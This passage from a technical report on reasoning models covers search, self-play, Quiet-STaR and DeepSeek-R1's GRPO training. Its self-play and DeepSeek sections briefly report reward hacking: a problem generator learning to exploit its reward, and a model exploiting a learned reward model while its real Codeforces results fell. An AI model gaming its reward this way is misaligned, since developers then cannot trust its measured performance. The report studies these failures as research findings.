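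Polu and colleagues identified two ways in which theorem proving differs from chess. A tactic can contain any mathematical expression, so the number of possible moves is infinite. A prover also has no opponent, so if a statement is too hard, nothing generates an easier one to practise on. The known remedy for the first problem was to have a language model suggest tactics. For the second, they argued that self-play mainly serves to provide a curriculum, and that a collection of statements of varied difficulty could provide one instead, even without proofs.

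Their loop has three steps:

1. Search for a proof of each statement. The model suggests eight tactics at a time, Lean runs them, and the search continues from the goal that the model expects to have the shortest remaining proof. It stops after 512 such expansions.
2. Keep the proofs that Lean accepts. Goals that the search reached but could not prove become negative examples for the model's predictions of proof length.
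3. Fine-tune the original model on everything collected so far, and repeat.

Eight rounds of search and retraining on about 25,000 statements from Lean's mathematical library raised the success rate on held-out statements from 56.3% to 62.6%, with one search per statement. The researchers estimated that using all the extra computation for more searches with an unchanged model would have improved results considerably more slowly.

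The clearest experiment used 5,600 computer-generated inequalities, graded from zero to six by the number of known theorems combined to generate each one. Polu and colleagues supplied proofs for only 100 easy examples. The model trained in their loop eventually proved six of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, while the unchanged model proved none, even as it was given more attempts. Six is few, but the trained model had progressed from easy problems to ones that repeated sampling had not solved.

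The gains were smaller on competition mathematics. The researchers translated 327 textbook and contest problems into Lean by hand to serve as practice, and the model proved 100 of them. The success rate on the test problems of miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, rose from 25.9% to 29.6% with one search per problem and from 33.6% to 36.6% with 64. This took the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computation on a single A100, a data-centre chip. The models could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps together.

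The comparison between retraining and repeated search matters more to a forecaster than the miniF2F score. OpenAI published it more than two years before o1, and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, was an author. The system trained on its own samples and had a perfectly reliable reward, but the model generated tactics from goals without writing out any thoughts in between.

### AlphaProof

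Google DeepMind (2024) announced a much larger system of this kind, AlphaProof, on 25 July 2024, seven weeks before o1. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces AlphaProof back to OpenAI's early theorem provers. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A 3-billion-parameter network reads the state of a proof, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. An AlphaZero-style search uses both outputs, and the network trains on what the search finds.

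DeepMind solved the shortage of practice problems by automating the translation that Polu and colleagues had done by hand. A language model turned about 1 million ordinary-language problems into 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

As training went on, AlphaProof needed less search to solve the same share of problems, much as Jones had found in Hex. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search, so more computation at answer time could not fully make up for less training.

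For the hardest problems, as well as searching, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them with reinforcement learning before returning to the original. The table gives the computation per problem on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips.

| Method at answer time | Computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
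|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The IMO figures exclude geometry. Polu and colleagues had solved 36.6% of the problems in the miniF2F test. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version with its smallest compute budget.

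Experts translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO into Lean by hand. AlphaProof proved three of them, including one that only five human contestants solved, after training on variants of each for two to three days. A separate system solved the geometry problem. The combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

### Search over ordinary text

Lean checks every step as a prover takes it, but something else has to judge a partial solution in ordinary text. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model itself as the judge. One of the paper's tests was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 proposes first operations, each of which leaves three numbers. It then rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe"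 or "impossible". A program keeps the five best sets and repeats the process until one number remains.

| GPT-4's method on 100 hard games | Success |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one option per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

The search generated about 5,500 tokens per game and the 100 chains about 6,700, so the two methods used roughly equal computation. But voting is a weak baseline for this game because anyone can check a solution with a calculator, so 49% is the fairer figure to compare with 74%.

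About 60% of the single chains had already failed after their first operation. A model has to backtrack to recover from such a failure. Tree of Thoughts does this with an outside program that keeps track of alternatives, whereas o1 learned to abandon a bad idea within a single chain.

Yao and colleagues chose tasks that need search, and their method helped much less on other tasks. On 100 GSM8K questions, it raised accuracy only from 86% to 90%. The method also depended on a strong model, since GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the Game of 24 problems with it. The success rate was 64% when GPT-4 made the proposals and GPT-3.5 judged them, but 31% when the roles were reversed, so the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the judging. The method did not train the model, so GPT-4 did not improve from one game to the next.

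Four months later, *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) borrowed more from AlphaZero. Its system, TS-LLM, replaced the prompted judge with a value function trained on the model's own solutions and their outcomes. The value function is much like OpenAI's 2021 verifier, but it steers a solution while the model is still writing it. In the Game of 24, with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 proposing moves, a breadth-first search solved 21.0% of the games with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 64.8% with the learned value function, which also had only 7 billion parameters.

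The paper emphasizes that its searches go 64 steps deep, compared with at most 10 in Tree of Thoughts. But that depth applies to a task in which a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 writes replies to earn a learned reward, and each step is a single token. On GSM8K, where each step was a sentence, the tree was at most eight steps deep.

To compare methods fairly, Feng and colleagues counted the tokens each one generated. Earlier work had often counted only finished answers, which leaves out the text that a search generates and discards. In the following results for Llama 2, tree search used about as many tokens as voting, or fewer.

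| Task | Majority voting | Voting weighted by a reward model | Best tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.8% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Game of 24 | 14.6% | 50.6% | 71.3% |
| Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) | 61.1% | 83.2% | 99.6% |

Tree search also did well in chess endgames, where the small GPT-2 won about 99% of the time with search, compared with 74% when it took the best of several samples. But in math word problems, the closest of these tasks to o1's later strengths, search beat weighted voting by only 0.2 points.

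Feng and colleagues also used TS-LLM's search to produce training data. They searched for solutions to the GSM8K training problems and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, which raised its accuracy without search from 41.4% to 47.9%. The same model reached 47.5% when fine-tuned instead on correct solutions from 100 samples per problem, generated without search. When the task was writing replies to score well on a learned reward, training on search results beat simple filtering but fell short of PPO, which had the advantage of many updates. The researchers expected more rounds to help but ran only one.

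### What o1 resembles

The TS-LLM results in mathematics suggest that tree search produces hardly better training data than sampling and filtering. If so, the simpler method is the one to scale up, although a reader in 2023 could easily have concluded that the next step was a better tree search.

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, o1-style training most resembles AlphaZero's use of search to generate training data, except that it samples chains of thought and checks their answers instead of searching a tree. The model explores any alternatives within the text of the chain. Some outsiders guessed that o1 also ran a tree search, but DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search for R1 and could not get it to work at scale.

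Training in the style of o1 does not look like self-play either. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) count o1 among the models trained with rewards for correct outcomes, and note that such methods still rely on questions and answers that people have selected. OpenAI has not said where o1's problems came from.

Search at answer time is still useful in formal proof, where software can check each step, though better training can replace much of it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compares several provers with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 48% of miniF2F problems with 32 attempts, and 55.0% with tree search and 3,200 attempts. STP, a prover trained partly on conjectures it wrote itself, solved 55.9% with 32 attempts. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 21.5% with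 the 3,200-attempt tree search, compared with 17.2% for STP.

### Models that set their own problems

"Self-play" covers several methods for language models, not all of which generate new problems. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) begins the modern line with SPIN, a 2024 method in which a model learns to tell its own earlier answers from human ones. People still supply the questions and reference answers. In later systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model also writes the problems.

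Absolute Zero uses short Python programs. A single model plays two roles, proposer and solver. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks its answer. The solver earns a reward for being right, and the proposer's reward depends on r̄, the solver's average success rate on the task:

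$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, and 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. It receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest task that the solver can still sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

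The system started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%, though none of the practice tasks were mathematics problems. Its average score on code rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. On code and mathematics together, the model beat the best comparable one trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points.

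The "zero data" in the title describes only the last stage of training, since the Qwen models had already learned from a vast amount of human text. In mathematics alone, several models trained on human problems did better, and the best averaged 45.8%. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. Overall gains rose from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen to 13.2 for one with 14 billion, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on human problems.

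Long runs have been more difficult. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes their plateau to a problem generator that learns to exploit its reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Survive or Collapse* that collapse is common, and they trace it more to the choice of problems than to the reward. When a strict filter decided which proposed tasks entered the training data, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, even one that measured only whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. A proposer with access to correct answers could make matters worse when the solver was rewarded only for consistency, because clean tasks helped the solver settle faster on answers that were consistent but wrong.

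AlphaZero needed no such filter in chess, because the rules guarantee that every position it reaches is legal and that every game has a result. For language models, other software has to provide that guarantee, so self-play has so far been limited to fields where such software exists. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies this approach to optimisation problems such as scheduling or allocating resources. One role writes the problems, the other turns them into equations, and a conventional solver checks the work of both.

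## Learning to think from ordinary text: Quiet-STaR, 2024

Quiet-STaR appeared in March 2024, just after the period this report covers, but it completes the line of work that began with STaR and preceded o1 by six months. Most earlier methods had to check answers against something, such as an answer key, a proof checker or the rules of a game, which limited them to problems that people had collected or software could generate. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn to reason from ordinary text instead.

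Writers leave out much of their reasoning. A proof skips steps, for example, and a reader who can fill them in has a better chance of guessing the next line. Quiet-STaR has the model generate a hidden thought before it predicts the text that follows, and rewards the thought according to how much it improves the prediction. The rest of the passage provides the correct answer, so almost any document can be used for training.

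### A thought after every token

Training on a passage has three steps:

1. Think. After every token, the model writes several short thoughts, each between a special start token and a special end token.
2. Talk. The model predicts the next few tokens of the passage both with and without the thought, and a small network called the mixing head blends the two predictions.
3. Learn. A policy-gradient update makes the more helpful thoughts more probable.

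Zelikman and colleagues trained on stretches of 256 tokens, with a thought written after each token. A language model predicts a next token at every position in a single pass, so they extended all the thoughts at once. Writing 12-token thoughts this way takes 12 passes through the model, compared with about 3,000 if the thoughts were written one at a time. Each thought can draw only on its own earlier tokens and the text before it.

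The start and end tokens are new to the model, so it has to learn what they mean. The researchers gave them the same initial representation as a long dash, which often marks a pause in ordinary text.

Thoughts make predictions worse at first because the model has never seen text interrupted in this way. The mixing head limits the damage. For each thought it produces a weight w, and the blended prediction is

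$$\log p^{\text{talk}}=(1-w)\log p^{\text{base}}+w\log p^{\text{thought}}$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the researchers removed the mixing head, the model soon learned to ignore its thoughts and did no better on other tasks. The head also made training less stable, since even a perfect thought earns nothing if its weight is zero.

### The reward

Suppose the model samples K thoughts, T₁ to T_K, after position j in a text X, and has to predict the next n tokens. The reward for thought k is the log-likelihood of those tokens minus the average over all the thoughts at that position:

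$$r_k=\log p^{\text{talk}}(X_{j+1:j+n}\mid X_{\le j},T_k)-\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K}\log p^{\text{talk}}(X_{j+1:j+n}\mid X_{\le j},T_m)$$

DeepSeek's GRPO also subtracts a group average.

According to one passage in the paper, magnesium nitride can be "formed by heating the metal". Suppose the model samples three thoughts after the words "can be". After the first thought, that the reaction starts with magnesium, the model gives the true next words a probability of 8%. After the second and third, the probabilities are 4% and 2%. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −2.53, −3.22 and −3.91. Subtracting their average, −3.22, gives rewards of +0.69, 0 and −0.69.

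The update makes the first thought more probable. It would normally also make the third less probable, but Zelikman and colleagues dropped negative rewards because training was more stable without them. The result resembles STaR's filter, except that more helpful thoughts get more weight.

This reward compares thoughts only with one another. If the model would have given the true words a probability of 10% without thinking, all three thoughts made the prediction worse, yet the first still gets a reward of +0.69. The researchers also tried comparing each thought with no thought, which worked well but scored about 0.5 points lower on GSM8K and 3 points lower on CommonsenseQA.

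Predicting more than one token ahead added 0.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on CommonsenseQA. A thought can clarify the meaning of the next phrase without determining its first word, so a reward based on a single token would miss some of the thought's value.

### Results with Mistral 7B

Zelikman and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B on web pages, then tested it on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA without worked examples or training on those tasks.

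| Training text | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| C4 (general web pages) | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebMath (technical web pages) | 10.9% | 47.2% |

Models trained with longer thoughts improved more. In several runs, however, accuracy eventually fell during training, perhaps because the training did not optimize the thoughts for these tests.

The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer immediately, with only its hidden thoughts to help. When the researchers let the original Mistral write out its reasoning and took a majority vote over eight solutions, it scored 40.6% on a sample of 128 problems. Adding hidden thoughts raised the score to 47.7%, or nine more correct answers. Written reasoning with voting therefore helped far more than hidden thoughts did, though combining them gave the highest score.

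On most tokens, thinking made almost no difference. The gains came from a small number of difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Quiet-STaR nevertheless generated a thought after every token, even when the next one was obvious.

### The cost, and a faster version

Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the thought tokens slowed the model. With 16 thought tokens, Mistral took 26 times as long to produce its first token. Generating 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt took 52.7 seconds instead of 3.2.

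Their own method shortens the thoughts in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 and then 8. A final round of reinforcement learning trains the model to predict as well without thoughts as it did with them.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Time to first token | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.028 s | 4.9% | 35.4% | 32.0% |
| Quiet-STaR, 8 thought tokens | 0.305 s | 7.2% | 39.3% | 34.5% |
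| Quiet-STaR, 16 thought tokens | 0.738 s | 9.8% | 45.3% | 39.2% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, 8 thought tokens | 0.305 s | 9.8% | 49.0% | 41.7% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, no thoughts | 0.028 s | 9.6% | 49.2% | 41.0% |

The table confirms the original gains and the benefit of longer thoughts, but the last row shows that a model can keep nearly all of the improvement without thinking when it answers. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, thinking still had some value. The average rose from 48.7% for the original model to 54.4% for the fast version without thoughts and 57.5% with 16 thought tokens. Quiet-STaR's gains are therefore only partly evidence that test-time compute helps.

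### How close it came to o1

Quiet-STaR applied reinforcement learning directly to a model's written thoughts, and longer thoughts gave better answers. The result on length is weaker than OpenAI's result for o1 because each thought length required its own training run, whereas OpenAI's plot was for a single finished model.

The thoughts were also too short for the model to make a mistake, notice it and try something else. During training, they couldn't build on one another because the model generated each thought without access to those at earlier positions. For a 500-token solution, 16-token thoughts total 8,000 tokens, split into 500 separate fragments. A reasoning model can use the same 8,000 tokens for one connected argument, and can stop early if the question is easy. Zelikman and colleagues suggested letting the model decide when a thought is worth writing, but didn't build this.

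The largest difference is that Quiet-STaR rewards a thought for helping to predict text, whether or not the thought is correct. If a web page contains an error, a thought that anticipates the error earns a reward. Quiet-STaR could therefore train on an almost unlimited supply of text, but without the checkable answers that o1 appears to have relied on.

### Pause tokens

Zelikman and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one from October 2023. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) let a model do extra computation before answering, without generating any words. They added copies of a meaningless "pause" token after the question and ignored the model's output until it reached the last one. Each pause token gives the model another set of internal calculations to use in its answer.

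"Think Before You Speak" (2023) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens, with pauses inserted at random places in the text, then fine-tuned it with pauses on nine tasks. The model beat a standard one on eight of them. It scored 18 points higher on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and 8 points higher on CommonsenseQA, but only 1 point higher on GSM8K (8.5% against 7.5%). Adding pauses only during fine-tuning produced smaller and less frequent gains, and lowered the GSM8K score.

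Quiet-STaR gained more than pause fine-tuning did, and Zelikman and colleagues took this as evidence that thoughts in words are better than pauses. The evidence is weak because Quiet-STaR's model, Mistral, was seven times larger than the one used for pause fine-tuning and was not fine-tuned on the test tasks.

Later research found that larger models can use meaningless tokens without being trained to do so. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put rows of dots or a counting sequence between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, another large open model. A row of dots had not helped Google's LaMDA in 2022, another negative result that did not carry over to stronger models.

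The dots also hold intermediate results, which Brauer and colleagues recovered from the models' internal states with 82% to 94% accuracy. When they copied the internal states at the dots from one question to another, the answer to the first question became much more probable. The pattern looked more like the model's usual single-step calculation spread over more positions than like a written derivation.

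### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text since 2025

After o1 and R1, several groups returned to Quiet-STaR's idea with stronger models and much longer thoughts. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and elsewhere had a model reason at length before predicting the next token, with a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the text and 0 if not. They argued that Quiet-STaR's reward encourages a thought to repeat the token it should help predict. An example in the Quiet-STaR paper partly supports this. Before the words "trickiest for students", one helpful thought included the phrase "to be the more difficult", which is closer to a guess at the next words than to reasoning.

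The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 20.4% to 23.8% on the hardest tokens. After a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with answers, it scored 58.3% on a 200-question test, compared with 52.7% for a model that had skipped the training on text. But the 14-billion-parameter model was already a reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, before the experiment began, so the results could not show whether ordinary text teaches reasoning to a model that lacks it.

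In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) tested this on base models. Their reward is the gain in log-likelihood over a slightly older copy of the model that predicts the same token without thinking. They then subtract the group's average reward, which cancels out the no-thought score because that score is the same for every thought at a position. The update therefore compares thoughts only with one another, as Quiet-STaR does.

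The length of the thoughts changed more. With a limit of 64 tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 11.5% on mathematics and science tests, down from about 34% before this training. With 2,048 tokens it averaged 42.2%, so Quiet-STaR's thoughts may simply have been too short.

The models' lead over conventionally trained ones shrank with later training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that these gains "compound". In their main experiment, the small Qwen model led one trained on the same text in the ordinary way by 5.2 points, and by 2.6 after both had gone through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on answers. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead over the standard version fell from 18.5 points to 2.8.

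In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a stronger model to insert thoughts into web text and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the result. They then applied reinforcement learning, with the stronger model judging whether each continuation matched the original. After a final stage of training on mathematics answers, the model averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12% with only that final stage. Some of this gain probably came from imitating the stronger model, since the fine-tuning alone helped considerably.

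In August 2026, Tang, Fang and colleagues pointed out in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* that earlier studies had compared reinforcement learning with a weak form of fine-tuning. Those studies fine-tuned reasoning models only on text without written-out thoughts, which disrupts the models' habit of reasoning at length. Tang, Fang and colleagues instead mixed such text with long chains of thought in a single round of fine-tuning. They then trained all their models with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics answers.

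| Training before reinforcement learning on answers | Final average on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Long chains of thought only | 59.0% |
| The same, then rewards for predicting the next token | 64.2% |
| The same, then rewards for predicting the next sentence | 63.6% |
| Long chains of thought mixed with ordinary solutions | 67.4% |

Rewarding prediction helped, but mixed fine-tuning helped more and used less than a sixtieth of the computing time. Adding prediction rewards after mixed fine-tuning brought no further gain. Tang and colleagues also found that the model could already predict nearly half of the supposedly difficult tokens without thinking, and that its thoughts shrank during training into a few repetitive templates. They tested the next-token method of Dong and colleagues and the next-segment method of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), but not RLP.

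To save compute, researchers have also added the thoughts before training. *REER-PT* (2026) inserts reasoning into the training text so that a model can learn from it through ordinary next-token prediction.

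## DeepSeek-R1 as a test of the earlier ideas

OpenAI has never published how it trained o1, so the best public evidence on which earlier ideas mattered comes from DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company released an open reasoning model, R1, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The abstract of the paper's first version claims performance comparable to the December 2024 release of o1. In September, Guo, Yang and colleagues published a fuller account in *Nature*, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, in response to the peer reviewers.

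R1 shows that one method is sufficient to train a model of this kind. If that method works without step rewards, they are not necessary, but OpenAI may still have used them, or something else that nobody outside the company has described.

### GRPO, an algorithm from February 2024

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), was public seven months before o1. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, also trains a value function, a second model of similar size that works much like OpenAI's 2021 verifier. GRPO does without one and compares the model's answers with each other:

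1. Sample a group of G answers to the same question.
2. Give each answer a reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

In the notation of the R1 paper, training maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

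Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, r̄ the group's average reward, σᵣ the standard deviation of the group's rewards and Aᵢ the advantage. The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip removes any gain from moving this ratio past a limit set by ε. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

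Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and four are right. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. At the first update ρᵢ is 1, so this is the policy-gradient update from the 29 + 57 example with larger weights. In the same toy model, one step of size 1 raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 34%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the chance would rise to only 29%.

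Dividing by the standard deviation matters most for hard questions. If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is +3.87. GRPO thus partly corrects for the small weight that the plain gradient gives hard questions, though the model still learns nothing from a question when every answer is wrong.

*DeepSeekMath* did not contain the R1 recipe, however. The reward came from a learned model rather than directly from an answer key, the model being trained had already been fine-tuned on 776,000 worked examples, and its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which was good for an open model but not a new kind of result. In a comparison using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, rewarding steps worked better than rewarding whole answers, but DeepSeek later chose to reward whole answers.

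The most lasting result from those experiments is that rejection-sampling fine-tuning worked much better when the answers came from the current model than when they all came from the starting model. The two versions performed about equally at first, but a gap later opened between them. This supports the suspicion that stale data held back STaR and its successors.

GRPO was probably not essential. Guo and colleagues report in their supplement that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH with a common default setting, but came close to it after tuning. GRPO mainly saves memory and computation. Guo and colleagues also note that a value function is especially hard to train for long chains of thought, because a model may later retract what it wrote, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer.

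### R1-Zero

DeepSeek built two models. R1-Zero is the purer experiment because it went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without training on worked examples in between. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A short template instructed the model to write its reasoning before its answer. A program then gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. It checked answers by comparing them with the known solution or running code against tests, and it did not score the reasoning.

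Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Guo and colleagues estimated that the run cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and not counting the base model.

Guo and colleagues found that single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in MATH rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers grew steadily longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The old limit had evidently been limiting the model's performance, even though it was 32 times the limit in *DeepSeekMath*.

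Self-correction increased as well. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Longer answers would contain more of these words anyway, so the count overstates the change. The timing of "wait" is better evidence. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one much-quoted solution to an equation with nested square roots, the model stops partway through, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and goes back to the beginning.

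Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the base model already reflected on its answers before reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found a fair number of self-reflections, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflections were not necessarily more accurate. Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defines it. The algorithm divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 100-token one. Training can therefore make wrong answers longer without improving the model's reasoning. The formula in the R1 paper does not show this division, so it is unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth in length came from it.

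R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on filtered samples and other data, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After first fine-tuning | After first reinforcement learning | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
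|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The extra stages made R1 much better at programming and as a general assistant, but they raised its AIME score by less than two points and lowered its score on the science questions by four. Nearly all of R1's mathematical ability came from applying answer-based reinforcement learning to a strong base model.

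On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens than R1 did and barely improved GPT-4o's score. R1 used under 7,000 tokens on easy problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. This is weaker evidence for the value of test-time compute than OpenAI's plot, which held the questions fixed.

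### Step rewards and tree search did not make it

DeepSeek tried process reward models and dropped them for three reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the rest of the training process. The researchers still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, the use OpenAI had tested in 2023.

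When DeepSeek's researchers trained a model using a reward model for helpfulness, the reward scores kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces fell, much as Gao and colleagues would have predicted in 2022. They therefore used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

The DeepSeek team tried Monte Carlo tree search by having the model divide its answers into tagged parts, searching over those parts with a value model, and training both models on the solutions they found. They limited the number of continuations at each point to keep the search manageable, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. It also depended on the value model, which they could not keep improving as AlphaZero's designers had. The search did help at answer time when they used a value model trained in advance.

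Guo and colleagues give no scores for either experiment, and they caution that their failures don't show the methods cannot work. Their report reflects one capable team's judgment about which methods were worth the computing time.

### The earlier cases beside R1

The table compares the earlier work with the five ingredients of a reasoning model. "Partly" under test-time compute means that a method improved with separate samples or an outside search, not with one longer chain of thought. The last column lists what R1 has in common with each method, whether or not DeepSeek got the idea from that work.

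| Work | Written reasoning | Trains on own samples | Reward from checkable answers | Gains from test-time compute | Self-correction | What R1 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, 2021–22 | yes | no | no | no | no | Steps before the answer |
| OpenAI's verifiers, 2021 | yes | verifier only | verifier only | partly | no | Many samples per question, but no verifier |
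| Majority voting, 2022 | yes | no | no | partly | no | An optional extra at answer time |
| OpenAI's theorem prover, 2022 | no | yes | yes | partly | no | A reliable automatic check, but no search |
| STaR, 2022 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | Learning from its own right answers, but no hints |
| DeepMind's final-answer rewards, 2022 | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | Rewards for answers alone |
| OpenAI's step labels, 2023 | yes | mainly the judge | no | partly | no | Nothing, after trials |
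| Tree of Thoughts, 2023 | yes | no | no | partly | by an outside program | Nothing, after trials |
| Quiet-STaR, 2024 | short thoughts | yes | no | partly | no | Reinforcement learning on the thoughts themselves |
| *DeepSeekMath*, 2024 | yes | yes | through a learned model | partly | no | GRPO |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | |

Of the 2022 work, DeepMind's training loop with final-answer rewards is the closest match to R1, followed by STaR. R1 left out step rewards and tree search, the two approaches that attracted more attention in 2023.

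Self-correction is the only ingredient that no earlier model in the table had learned. It emerged from rewarding answers, without DeepSeek designing it in, once the base model was strong enough, the length limit generous and the training run long. Guo and colleagues name hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation as the key to drawing out what a pretrained model can already do, but this leaves open how much it could already do.

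### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

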